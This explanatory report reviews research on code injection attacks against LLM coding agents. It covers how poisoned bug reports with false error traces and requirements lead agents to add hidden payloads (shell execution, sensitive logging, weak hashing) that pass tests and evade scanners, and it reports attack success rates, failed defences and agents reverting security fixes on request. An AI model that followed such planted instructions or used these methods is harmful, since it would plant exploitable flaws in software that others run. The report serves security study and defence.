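# Code injection attacks on LLM agents that write software

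## How a coding agent turns text into code, and where an attacker can enter

A coding agent is a large language model (LLM) that reads a task, edits files and runs tools in a loop until it marks the task as done. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, add features and maintain old software, and some projects have connected them directly to the page where users report problems. Much of the text an agent reads comes from strangers. In a code injection attack, an attacker uses that text to get the agent to add code of the attacker's choosing (the payload) to the software it produces. The attacker doesn't need permission to change the code, because the agent already has that permission.

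Much of the research is on program repair. The agent is given an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on a code-hosting site such as GitHub, and proposes a patch, which is a set of code changes.

### One run, step by step

Astropy, a Python library for astronomers, once had a bug in the code that works out whether a nested model is separable. The bug report is now a standard test task, and *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities* (Trad, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses it as its opening example. Suppose an agent receives that report.

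The program that surrounds the model, called the harness, first builds a prompt from the report, some standing instructions and a list of available tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the next steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The system converts the prompt into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates new tokens in reply. The reply is either a final message or a request for a tool call, such as listing a directory. If it is a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again.

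With the astropy bug, an agent might search the repository for the faulty function, open the file and run a few lines to reproduce the wrong answer. Each action returns text, which goes into the prompt. The agent then edits the function, runs the project's tests, reads any failures and edits again. The run ends when the model writes a message without a tool call. By then the agent has changed files on disk, and those changes are usually what the user wanted. On a hosting site they become a patch. CI/CD jobs (the automated jobs that build, test and release software when a repository changes) then test the patch, and a maintainer may or may not read it before it is merged.

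Each new prompt in the loop contains the whole of the previous one, which helps an attacker. A single run can include hundreds of tool calls, but a sentence from the first file the agent opened is still in the prompt when the agent makes its last edit, unless the harness has shortened the conversation. Codex does this once the conversation passes a set length.

### One sequence of tokens

The first prompt in Codex starts with a system message, the tool definitions and the instructions, followed by a description of the agent's permissions and working directory, and then the user's request. Each item has a role. According to OpenAI's format guide for the gpt-oss models, these models receive the messages as a single string, in which special markers open and close each message and name its role. When messages conflict, the guide gives priority to the system role, then developer, user, assistant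 and tool. File contents usually come back as a tool message, so they are supposed to have the least authority.

The model itself has to apply that ranking as it predicts each token from the preceding text, and no separate program enforces it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that current LLMs have no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt, and that training and labelling add only the idea of one.

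Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how much role labels affect a model's internal representation of text. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each role's markers in turn and trained a simple classifier to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Because the wording was the same for every role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then marked the users' text in 200 real conversations as tool output. The wording of this text outweighed its label, since across four open models the classifier assigned a probability of 76–88% to the user role and at most 20% to tool output.

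How strongly the model internally registered a planted command as user text also predicted whether the attack worked. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent upload a secret file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the command registered least as user text and 70% when it registered most. Stating in plain words that a passage came from the user was enough to make it register more strongly as user text.

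Models block many crude attacks. In another test by Ye and colleagues, a fake user command hidden in a web page succeeded in 0–2% of runs on every model but one. When the attacker added forged reasoning in the model's own style, the rate rose to 56–70%. They conclude that models detect familiar attacks rather than identify where a text came from. The internal measurements cover only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it is unclear whether the largest models distinguish roles any better.

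Better labels would do little to protect an agent that takes its tasks straight from an issue tracker, because the stranger's text is the task and the agent must follow at least part of it to fix anything.

### What "injection" means here

Security engineers have used the word "injection" for decades. In classical code injection, a program takes input and executes it as code. The best-known form is SQL injection, in which text a visitor types into a web form becomes part of a command to the site's database. Programmers can reliably prevent this with a parameterised query, which makes the database treat the input as data whatever it contains.

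In indirect prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in material that a model reads while working, so that the model follows them as if they came from its user. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's LLM to approve it. He doubts that anyone will find an equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from instructions, because the model doesn't inherently distinguish between the two.

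For coding agents, *code injection* means getting attacker-chosen code into the software an agent produces. The damage comes later, to whoever runs that software. *Command execution* means getting the agent to run an attacker's command on the machine it works on, which does immediate damage whether or not the software changes. *Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies command execution in the coding editors Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which can run terminal commands with the editor's privileges.

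A single attack can involve all of these. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction in a repository file telling the agent to run a setup script. If the agent obeys, the attack is indirect prompt injection, and running the script is command execution. If the script alters a source file and the agent includes the change in its patch, the attack is also code injection. The injected code may itself contain a classic injection flaw. In Trad and colleagues' astropy example, the agent fixed the bug but also added a helper function that would run any command an attacker could place in the program's environment settings.

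An attacker can also inject code without misleading any model. In *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) let the attacker change the code after the coding agent has written it. The outcome then depends on whether the downstream agents detect the change.

### Who can write to the agent's input

Untrusted text is any text in the agent's input that someone other than its user or operator could have written. The places where it enters differ mainly in who can access them.

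| Entry point | Who can write there | What it supplies to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Issues and written requirements | On a public project, usually anyone with an account; in a company, whoever drafts the requirements | The task |
| Repository files | Contributors whose changes the project has accepted; authors of templates and rule files that developers copy in | Existing code, documentation, standing orders |
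| Dependencies | Maintainers of outside packages, and anyone who takes over their accounts | Library code and its documentation |
| Tool outputs | Authors of web pages, operators of outside tool servers, people whose input ends up in a log | Information gathered during the run |
| Messages between agents | Anyone who controls one of the agents, or the channel or database between them | Code or verdicts from an earlier stage |

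An issue is the easiest way in for an attacker. Trad and colleagues assume an attacker who can submit or influence an issue and read the public code, but who has no other access to the repository, no access to the tests or the pipeline, and no knowledge of which agent will do the work. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *When Correct Patches Become Vulnerable*, also let the attacker submit trial issues and look at the resulting patches. *Twin Agent* (2026) describes the same route as a way to get a backdoor into the repository.

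Repositories can contain instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which a coding agent reads as standing instructions for the project. Developers often take these files from the internet. Liu and colleagues took theirs from a public collection with more than 33,000 GitHub stars, and they remark that few people will check long files from outside sources line by line.

Outside tools are a further problem because an agent can act through them as well as read from them. Many connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. According to Bolin, the sandbox that Codex describes to its model covers only the built-in shell tool, and MCP tools must enforce their own limits.

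An attacker needs much more access to tamper with messages between agents than to file a bug report. In the system Bowers and colleagues built, the coding agent writes code to a database and a testing agent reads it from there. Their attacker has full access to that code, which in practice would require an insider, social engineering or a separate software flaw. High success rates for this attack and for attacks through public bug reports are therefore quite different findings.

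### Injected code and ordinary insecure code

Models also write insecure code when nobody is attacking them, and a fair share of the code that passes its tests has security flaws. An accidental flaw may look the same as an injected one, for instance a file path that the program never checks. But an attacker who injected a flaw already knows where it is and what triggers it, and would have to find an accidental one before exploiting it.

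Trad and colleagues look for one particular payload in each patch, because counting all vulnerable patches would mix the two. Their checking program requires the expected attacker-controlled input, the expected dangerous operation, and a call that connects both to the repaired code, so a helper function that nothing calls does not count. They then apply the patch in an isolated container, supply the trigger, and look for a harmless marker that proves the payload runs.

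Chen and colleagues start from a looser assumption, that code is vulnerable if it is flagged by static analysis, which is software that searches code for known dangerous patterns without running it. An accidental flaw could meet that condition. They also require the planted function to be reachable and to produce observable adversarial behaviour, and they run their agents on the unmodified issues as a baseline with no attacker.

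### Counting successes

Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved, as judged by tests, on the first attempt. Trad and colleagues define three further measures over N attempts with poisoned issues. If F patches pass the required tests, I patches contain the payload and connect it to running code, and S patches do both, then:

- fix rate = F/N
- injection success rate = I/N
- attack success rate = S/N

In an invented example, an agent makes one attempt at each of 100 tasks with poisoned issues. Seventy patches pass the tests, 60 contain a connected payload, and 45 do both. The same agent solves 72 of the 100 tasks when given the original, clean issues.

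| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 on clean issues | 72 of 100 | 72% |
| Fix rate | 70 of 100 | 70% |
| Injection success rate | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Attack success rate | 45 of 100 | 45% |
| Attack success rate among correct patches | 45 of 70 | 64% |

A maintainer who tracks only accuracy would see a drop of two points. The fix rate and the injection success rate aren't enough to calculate the attack success rate, because with 70 and 60 patches the overlap could be anything from 30 to 60. The last row follows Chen and colleagues' Correct-ASR, which divides by the correct patches alone and is therefore higher than the plain rate whenever some attempts fail the tests.

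The same 100 runs would score differently under the measures used in other studies. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the editor executes an unauthorised command, so the score would be zero if the agent wrote bad code but ran nothing improper. Bowers and colleagues define success as malicious code that is in the output and runs in production, but they measure whether the function remains in the output. With a single coding agent and no check after it, that figure is 100% by construction. They also measure Pass@1 on easier material, the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark.

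### What SWE-bench tests check

The astropy task belongs to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, each paired with the code from before the fix. *SWE-bench* (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed changes to a project) and kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the test files. It also required at least one test that failed before the change and passed after it, which left 2,294 tasks. Trad and colleagues build on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks. Human engineers filtered out vague issues and overly restrictive tests to create it, according to *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026).

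The agent never sees the benchmark's tests. *Kozuchi Agent* (2026) defines a successful patch as one that passes the tests that expose the issue and does not break the existing regression tests, which cover things that already worked. Both sets compare the program's behaviour with expected results on chosen inputs, so they don't check for behaviour that nobody requested. A patch that fixes the bug but also adds a function that does nothing on any tested input will pass. Chen and colleagues point out that many real projects rely on the same kind of evidence, and that some merge a change automatically once its tests pass.

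The tests also miss ordinary mistakes. Yu, Cao and colleagues (*SWE-ABS*, 2026) wrote stronger tests for about half of the 500 Verified tasks, and 19.78% of the patches that had previously passed then failed. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%. In the injection studies, a "correct" patch is therefore one that passed the available tests, and some of those patches probably do not fix the bug.

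Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed". OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives increasing contamination as a reason to move to another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. Contamination means that the tasks or their solutions were in the models' training data. It inflates scores on clean and poisoned issues alike, so it distorts a comparison between the two less than it distorts either score. The comparison could still mislead, because an agent that has memorized a fix can reproduce it whatever the issue says, and may look more resistant to attack than it would on a new bug.

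## How a bug report can steer an agent into writing a vulnerable patch

Because a bug report is the agent's task, an attacker who writes one only needs to add a request that looks like part of the repair, and doesn't have to forge a command from the user.

### What an agent takes from a report

A typical bug report includes an error trace (the list of function calls in progress when the program failed), a short script that reproduces the failure, and a statement of what the program should do instead. Chen and colleagues designed SWExploit, a tool that writes malicious reports, around the idea that agents use these three parts to decide where to edit and what to write. A false trace can point the agent to a function the attacker chose. A false script can make that function appear to need something that doesn't exist yet, and a false requirement can describe the missing piece, so the payload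 looks like code that still needs to be written. Odd details in a trace are weak evidence that it is fake, because different machines produce slightly different traces for the same bug.

Przymus, Happe and Cito (2025), in *Adversarial Bug Reports as a Security Risk*, explain the success of their own attacks in a similar way. Their reports were written the way developers write them and included code snippets and project details, all of which also help agents fix real bugs. The researchers think this context anchors the agent to the code the attacker wants changed. The agent didn't always need much context, though, and produced a plausible patch even for a barely justified request to revert recent changes.

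### The astropy bug with two additions

The original astropy bug report describes a wrong result for nested models. Trad and colleagues kept that description and appended a false error trace in which a function near the real bug appeared to be undefined. They also appended a requirement that the function start with a preprocessing step, which would let an outside component take part in the calculation.

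They gave this report to mini-SWE-agent, a small agent that works entirely through a command line. Its patch corrected the calculation but also added a helper function that reads a command from an environment variable (a setting that a program inherits from the system that starts it) and runs the command in a shell. The patch calls the helper at the start of the function named in the false trace, so the helper runs whenever astropy uses that function. If the variable is not set, the helper does nothing, and the patch passed the tests.

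Much legitimate software lets users name an outside program in a setting, so the extra requirement isn't absurd. It is also of limited use to an attacker, who would still have to set the variable wherever astropy runs, and someone who can do that often has some control of the machine already. Trad and colleagues chose which function each malicious issue would target by looking at the project's actual fix, which a real attacker would not have. They did not show that fix to the model that wrote the issues or to the agent under attack.

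### Reports with no real bug behind them

In a study that appeared in September 2025, Przymus and colleagues had Devstral, an open model small enough for a home computer, write 51 false bug reports for five well-known Python projects. None of the reports was meant to get a real bug fixed as well. The researchers gave them to SWE-agent, a repair agent with its own file and command tools, running Claude Sonnet 4. Two security experts judged whether each patch did what the attacker wanted.

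| What the report tried to do | Reports | Attacker's goal met | Patches that failed the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undo an earlier security fix | 14 | 13 | 7 |
| Insert insecure code | 14 | 10 | 4 |
| Add test code that attacks the CI/CD system | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Waste reviewers' time on pointless changes | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Add unrelated content to the project | 5 | 5 | 0 |

In one case, the bug report was a complaint that a security fix in Django, a popular web framework, rejected legitimate pages. SWE-agent removed the fix. Neither GitHub Copilot's automatic review nor CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, flagged the change.

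The overall success rate of 90% (46 of 51) includes 13 reports that only wasted effort. Of the 38 reports that aimed at a vulnerability, 33 met their goal. Eleven of the 38 patches failed the tests outright, so between 22 and 27 met the attacker's goal without failing. Attacks that undid a security fix were the easiest of these to catch by testing, perhaps because developers often add a test with such a fix.

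Przymus and colleagues found that the reports cost about $0.0003 each to produce on average, compared with $0.87 for the agent's attempt to resolve one. Their best screening model caught 24 of the 51 reports in advance. CodeQL flagged none of the patches, and Copilot attached security comments to 30.

### Real bugs with a piece of bad advice

A false bug report may lead to a patch that breaks something, and maintainers have little reason to want a patch for a bug that doesn't exist. In *When "Correct" Is Not Safe*, Peng, Song and colleagues (2025) started from real issues instead. Their FCV attack (for "functionally correct yet vulnerable") appends a few lines of developer-style advice to an issue. An attempt succeeds only if the patch fixes the reported bug, passes the full test suite and contains the weakness the attacker chose. The paper's first version appeared on 15 October 2025, shortly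 after SWExploit's, and Chen and colleagues describe the two as concurrent work. SWExploit builds on the reports of Przymus and colleagues.

Peng and colleagues allow the attacker only one attempt. They argue that repeated trial issues could attract attention, and that this setup also represents a developer who innocently copies advice from a tainted tutorial or forum answer. The agent receives the same text in both cases.

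Peng and colleagues tested mini-SWE-agent, SWE-agent and OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, each with four models. Most of the successful attacks involved one weakness, in which the bug report recommended extra logging for debugging and the resulting code wrote sensitive values to the logs. This worked in 40.7% of attempts on OpenHands with GPT-5 mini. Agents routinely add logging, whereas models have learned to avoid some of the operations that the other three weaknesses require. Averaged over all four weaknesses and all four models, the success rate was 14.7% for SWE-agent, 10.4% for mini-SWE-agent and 9.7% for OpenHands. The reported peaks are harder to interpret, because the paper gives a maximum of 50.0% for SWE-agent with GPT-5 mini in one place and an overall rate of 62.9% in another.

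Without an attack, 4.3–6.0% of mini-SWE-agent's correct patches contained a weakness, depending on the model. With Kimi-K2, the rate for the logging weakness rose from 0.8% on clean issues to 54.2% under attack.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues put the bad advice in the issue but forced every step before the final patch to match a recording of a clean run. The agent therefore opened the right files and showed sound reasoning until it wrote the patch. With Kimi-K2, the attack still succeeded 47.5% of the time. They attribute this to contamination of the model's cache, which stores the results of processing earlier text. More simply, the issue was still in the prompt when the model wrote the patch, and the cache is just the stored result of processing that prompt. Someone who watched only the agent's actions would have seen nothing wrong before the patch.

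### SWExploit as an optimisation problem

Chen and colleagues wanted a patch that fixes the bug and contains code an attacker can actually trigger. They state this as a constrained optimisation problem. In slightly simplified notation, let A be the agent, C the codebase and T the project's set of tests, each consisting of an input x and the correct output y. Given an issue J, the agent produces a patch p = A(C, J). Write run(C + p, x) for what the patched program does on input x. The attacker has a trigger input a and a harmful result h in mind, and a function L scores how close the program comes to producing h. The attacker then looks for the issue J that will

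- maximise L(run(C + p, a), h)
- subject to p = A(C, J)
- and run(C + p, x) = y for every test (x, y) in T.

The attacker controls only J. The agent reads the issue and writes the patch, and the attacker can't inspect the agent or calculate how a change of wording will affect its output. Trad and colleagues replace the score with the yes-or-no condition used to calculate their attack success rate.

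The last constraint covers only the inputs in T, and SWExploit relies on this. Suppose an honest patch q passes every test, and a patch p is identical to q except for some extra code that runs only when the input meets a condition c. If no test input meets c, then run(C + p, x) = run(C + q, x) = y for every test, so the tests can't distinguish the two patches. Additional tests will help only if one of their inputs meets c, and the attacker has chosen c to make that unlikely.

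Chen and colleagues call the extra code a ghost branch. It appears in the patch but not in the test results. A tool that records which lines the tests run would show that the tests never ran it, but legitimate patches often include untested lines too, for example to handle rare errors.

### The three stages

SWExploit starts from a real issue and, in its first stage, looks for a place in the program where the payload will be reachable. It reads the error trace, runs the program on the input that caused the bug, and notes which functions are involved and what kind of data they receive. A language model then ranks the functions that could carry the trigger. This stage matters because agents can easily write a harmful function that nothing ever calls.

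In the second stage, an auxiliary model writes the false trace, reproduction script and requirement, and blends them into the original report. It keeps most of the original wording so that the agent can still fix the real bug. The rewritten reports scored above 0.93 against the originals on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 indicates the same meaning.

The third stage is refinement. SWExploit submits the issue to the agent, examines the patch and rewrites the issue if the payload is missing, for up to ten rounds. It can't calculate the score L here because the agent's code and the input that will trigger it aren't known in advance. Instead, it checks whether the patch contains the payload and whether other code calls it, without running the tests or the payload. SWExploit therefore has a simpler target than the one in the formula, and relies on the preserved bug description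 to satisfy the tests.

Chen and colleagues measured what each stage contributes by removing one at a time from an attack on mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The full method produced a connected payload in 77% of patches. This fell to 53% without refinement, 31% without the rewriting stage and 1% without the search for an injection point. An attacker with one attempt would therefore succeed fairly often, provided the issue directs the agent to the right part of the program.

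### Results by agent and model

In the main experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked three agents on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 relatively self-contained tasks from SWE-bench. They ran mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent with five models and ExpeRepair with two, making twelve combinations of agent and model. The payload ran an operating-system command, which only created a directory in the tests where they triggered it.

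In the table, "flagged" means a correct patch met the paper's static definition of vulnerable, and "triggered" means the researchers got the payload in a correct patch to run. The last column is the attack success rate over all tasks, which is the Pass@1 on poisoned issues multiplied by the flagged share.

| Agent and model | Pass@1, clean issues | Pass@1, poisoned issues | Correct patches flagged | Correct patches triggered | All tasks: fixed and flagged |
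|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 17% | 75% | 33% | 13% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42% | 41% | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 48% | 48% | 78% | 53% | 37% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 30% | 74% | 46% | 22% |
| mini-SWE-agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11% | 11% | 91% | 73% | 10% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26% | 16% | 82% | 37% | 13% |
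| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 32% | 82% | 39% | 26% |
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 46% | 45% | 87% | 45% | 39% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 30% | 75% | 44% | 23% |
| SWE-agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16% | 10% | 84% | 42% | 8% |
| ExpeRepair, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41% | 38% | 71% | 31% | 27% |
| ExpeRepair, Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 48% | 75% | 42% | 36% |

The 0.91 in the paper's abstract is the share of correct patches that were vulnerable, about 30 out of 33, for mini-SWE-agent with Gemini 2.0 Flash, which fixed only 11% of the bugs. An attacker would do far better against Claude Sonnet 4, where 36–39% of all tasks ended in a patch that was both correct and flagged as vulnerable. A better repair model produces more working patches in which an attacker can hide a payload. These models are old by now, and the strongest, Claude Sonnet 4, dates from May 2025.

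The attack's success also depends on which model the attacker uses to help write the issue. When the target was mini-SWE-agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 50% of patches contained a payload if the issues were written with Gemini 2.0 Flash's help, and 91% did if they were written with Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

Chen and colleagues compared SWExploit with three other attacks, none of which compromised more than 20% of correct patches. The comparison probably overstates SWExploit's advantage. They adapted the method of Przymus and colleagues to work from real issues, which it was not designed to do. They also tested the FCV attack mainly with a command-execution payload, although it works best with logging, and they counted a payload only if other code called it. The numbers for the third attack, RedCodeAgent, look unreliable. They are the same for mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent on all five models, and for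 Claude Sonnet 4 the reported rate is zero among all patches but 8% among correct ones.

### Transfer and defences

An attacker may not know which model a project uses, so Chen and colleagues tested issues written against one model on others. Some worked as well on the new model as on the original, or better. Chen and colleagues report these results as normalised scores, which show the pattern more clearly than the size of the effect. Trad and colleagues criticise SWExploit for being tied to its target agent. When they reran its attacks on three other models, the success rates were only 18.8–26.4%, though they had to reconstruct the issues for four of the five payloads.

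Chen and colleagues also tried four defences. A filter that measured how surprising an issue's text is to a language model did worse than random guessing. A detector for harmful content scored zero on F1, a measure that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, where 1 is perfect. Gemini 2.5 Pro, acting as an LLM judge, reached an F1 of at most 0.68. Rephrasing each issue before the agent read it only reduced the share of patches with a payload from 77% to 75% with one model and from 79% to 77% with another, probably because a faithful paraphrase keeps the malicious request.

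### Will anyone read the patch?

The threat model for SWExploit assumes either that the project merges changes automatically when the tests pass or that the reviewer is careless. Chen and colleagues support this with earlier research on merge bots and on maintainers who approve changes under time pressure. They add that patches can be too long to check. The patches in their data average 764 lines, and the longest has 19,702.

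Length is a poor explanation for why a reviewer would miss an attack like the one on astropy. The harmful code is a short function and a line that calls it, and a shell command looks out of place in a module for mathematical models. Przymus and colleagues asked an experienced developer and a security specialist to review their false bug reports. All of the reports seemed plausible at first, but on closer inspection the reviewers judged that a person could stop most of them. Requests to undo a security fix were among the harder ones to recognise.

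The assumption is therefore reasonable for projects that merge patches once they pass the tests, but much less so for projects where someone checks each change for security problems. The success rates in these studies measure how often a bad patch reaches review, and none of them includes a reviewer's decision.

Before the merge, SWExploit also needs a project that passes strangers' issues to an agent and has a real, unfixed bug with an error trace and a way to reproduce it. The benchmark supplies all of this, but an attacker would have to find such a bug, and another user might report it first. Refinement then takes up to ten trial patches, and ten near-identical issues on a public tracker would look strange. An attacker could avoid this by refining the issue privately on a copy of the repository with a similar agent, but the attack would then succeed only if the issue also worked on the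 project's own agent.

### Is the patch really vulnerable?

Under their static definition, Chen and colleagues counted code as vulnerable if Bandit, an analysis tool for Python, flagged a function and other code called it. This definition weakens their claim that the attack is stealthy, because a project that ran Bandit with the same settings and read its warnings would have been alerted to every attack counted as successful under this definition. They do show that the payload gets past functional tests.

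Other payloads may get past the scanner too. Bandit flagged only 10.4–13.2% of the successful patches in Trad and colleagues' study, and CodeQL missed everything in Przymus and colleagues'. A definition based on one scanner will miss any harmful code the scanner doesn't recognise.

The definition can also overcount vulnerable patches. In every row of the table, the triggered share is lower than the flagged share. With mini-SWE-agent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Chen and colleagues flagged 80% of the correct patches but triggered a vulnerability in only 10%. They tried a limited set of inputs, so the true share could be higher. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the same agent, they triggered a vulnerability in about a quarter of all tasks, which is a safer estimate of the danger than the 78% flagged.

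Even if a payload runs in the laboratory, an attacker still needs a way to trigger it in practice. Chen and colleagues treat this as outside their scope. Their trigger is a piece of text that must reach one particular function. This is easy if a website passes its visitors' input to that function, but may be impossible if the software runs only on a researcher's own data.

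## How accurate agents remain while they write injected code

Coding agents often write insecure code even when nobody is attacking them, and much of it passes the tests, so high accuracy is weak evidence of security. In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, on SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests. The agent delivered a working feature for 93.01% of the requests, but one that was also secure for only 28.49%.

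### Insecure code without an attacker

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, built the SusVibes tasks from changes to open-source Python projects that fixed a security flaw and came with new tests. For each change, they went back to the version before the fix, had one agent delete the flawed feature, and had another write a request for it that described only what the feature should do. The project's tests from before the fix check whether the rewritten feature works, and the tests that came with the fix check whether it repeats the flaw. On every task, the original human code passes the functional tests but fails the security tests.

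In one task, the agent writes the Django function that checks a password against the stored one. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a version that would pass any test that checks only for correct results, but it returned immediately when an account had no usable password. An attacker who timed the responses could work out which usernames exist.

The table shows results from both studies. The last column is the share of working solutions that are secure (the third column divided by the second).

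| Agent and model | Working | Working and secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| SWE-agent, GPT-5.4 | 54.30% | 17.74% | 33% |
| Claude Code, GPT-5.4 | 59.14% | 14.52% | 25% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.4 | 93.01% | 28.49% | 31% |
| OpenCode, GPT-5.6-Luna | 81.72% | 22.04% | 27% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91.94% | 19.35% | 21% |

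With GPT-5.4, switching from SWE-agent to OpenCode raised the share of solutions that worked by almost 39 percentage points, but the share of those working solutions that were secure hardly changed. OpenCode produced more working features that were secure, and also many more that were insecure.

These scores depend on how the researchers count. Le and colleagues accept a task if its test failures stay within an allowance set for that task. They also report the share of individual security tests passed, which for GPT-5.4 averages 77.55% across the three agents, so the gap looks much smaller by this measure. The per-task score is more relevant, however, because an attacker needs only one flaw that works.

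When Zhao and colleagues told SWE-agent which type of weakness each task involved, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 15.1%, while the share that worked, secure or not, fell from 57.0% to 55.4%. When the agent had to identify the likely weaknesses itself, 14.5% of solutions were both working and secure, and 50.0% worked. Some solutions that had been correct and secure stopped working, and the researchers suspect that the agent focused on security and neglected ordinary requirements.

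The results are very different for ordinary bug fixes. Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) looked for new vulnerabilities in patches for more than 20,000 SWE-bench issues, none written by an attacker. They ran three static analysis tools on the changed files before and after each patch, kept only files in which at least two tools reported something new, and checked the findings by hand. Llama 3.3, an older open model working without an agent, introduced 135 vulnerabilities, compared with 12 in the developers' fixes. On the 2,294 issues in the SWE-bench test set, the newer GPT-5.4 nano introduced three and the developers two. OpenHands with Claude 3.5 Sonnet introduced 44 on the same set, but they came from only 11 issues (about 0.5%).

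In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) studied patches that appeared to work. They gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent frameworks, all running GPT-4o-mini, which produced 1,030 valid runs. Each patch had to parse and pass the available functional checks. They then scanned it with Bandit, scored it for risky combinations, such as user input and a shell command in the same patch, and reviewed the flagged patches by hand. They confirmed 170 insecure patches, about 17% of all runs. In almost half of these, the agent had left out a necessary protection. One agent was supposed to fix code that passed outside input to a shell. It added a length check and renamed some variables but kept the dangerous call, which the tests missed because they used only harmless inputs.

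The rates differ so much mainly because the tasks differ. Every SusVibes task contains a known security pitfall and a test for it, whereas most SWE-bench bugs have little to do with security. Sajadi and colleagues will also have missed flaws that fewer than two scanners detected. Even so, agents seem to introduce few serious flaws when they fix ordinary bugs, so if most patches written under attack contain the payload, the attack must be the cause in almost every case.

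### How SWEADV works

Trad and colleagues used ordinary bugs of this kind to measure accuracy and injection together. Their benchmark, SWEADV, appeared in September 2026 and contains 150 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each task has five malicious versions of its issue, which makes 750 issues in total. The five versions ask for different payloads:

- command execution, which runs a command the attacker supplies
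- unsafe deserialization, which turns attacker-supplied data back into program objects and can run code in the process
- path traversal, which writes a file wherever the attacker chooses
- denial of service, which makes the program do so much work that it stops responding
- weak hashing, which protects sensitive values with an outdated method

To build an issue, a script finds the function that the project's real fix changes most. The script then fills in a template for the payload, a helper function that uses an attacker-controlled value in a dangerous operation. Gemini 2.5 Pro uses the filled-in template and the original bug report to write a new report that asks for both the repair and the helper.

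Mini-SWE-agent, also running Gemini 2.5 Pro, then tries to resolve the new report, and a program checks whether the patch contains the helper and calls it from the right place. If so, the report enters the benchmark. Otherwise, Gemini gets feedback and writes another version. The patch doesn't have to pass the project's tests at this stage.

The real experiment used the same agent with three other models: GPT-5-Mini, MiniMax-M2.5 and DeepSeek-R. Each model received the same text, with no further tuning. Trad and colleagues counted only payloads connected to the repaired code, and ran patches to confirm that the triggers worked.

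### Fix rates and attack success

| Model | Fix rate, clean issues | Fix rate, malicious issues | Injection success rate | Attack success rate | Passing patches with a payload (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 55.3% | 63.5% | 81.7% | 52.5% | 83% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 76.0% | 72.9% | 75.2% | 54.0% | 74% |
| DeepSeek-R | 67.3% | 64.1% | 76.3% | 48.5% | 76% |

The last column is the published attack success rate divided by the published fix rate on malicious issues. For GPT-5-Mini, that is 52.5/63.5, or about 83%. A maintainer who merged every passing patch for these issues would merge a payload about three times out of four, or more often.

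The same rates show that the payload and the repair hardly affect each other. If they were independent, the attack success rate would equal the fix rate multiplied by the injection success rate. That product is 51.9% for GPT-5-Mini, 54.8% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 48.9% for DeepSeek-R, all within a percentage point of the measured values. A maintainer therefore learns almost nothing about whether a patch contains the payload from seeing it pass the tests, probably because the payloads do nothing until someone supplies the trigger, and the tests never supply it.

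The fix rate alone understates the attack's harm because it includes patches that fix the bug but also contain a payload. Subtracting the attack success rate from the fix rate gives the share of attempts that fixed the bug without a payload. That share was 11% for GPT-5-Mini, about 19% for MiniMax-M2.5 and 16% for DeepSeek-R.

Accuracy held up slightly less well in Chen and colleagues' tests of SWExploit. Average Pass@1 across twelve combinations of agent and model fell from 34.5% on clean issues to 30.5% on malicious ones. Three combinations showed no drop, but two lost ten percentage points. A drop of that size would be visible in a controlled comparison, but a real project has no clean copy of the same issue to compare with, and agents also fail to fix many legitimate bug reports.

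Success also varied with the payload. Weak hashing succeeded most often, at 64.0% with MiniMax-M2.5, while path traversal reached 44.7% with the same model and 40.0% with DeepSeek-R. Trad and colleagues suggest that a weak hash fits into a small helper function, whereas code that writes files is more likely to interfere with the tests or the surrounding program. The average success rate counts weak hashing and command execution equally, although weak hashing is usually a much less serious flaw.

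### Why GPT-5-Mini fixed more bugs under attack

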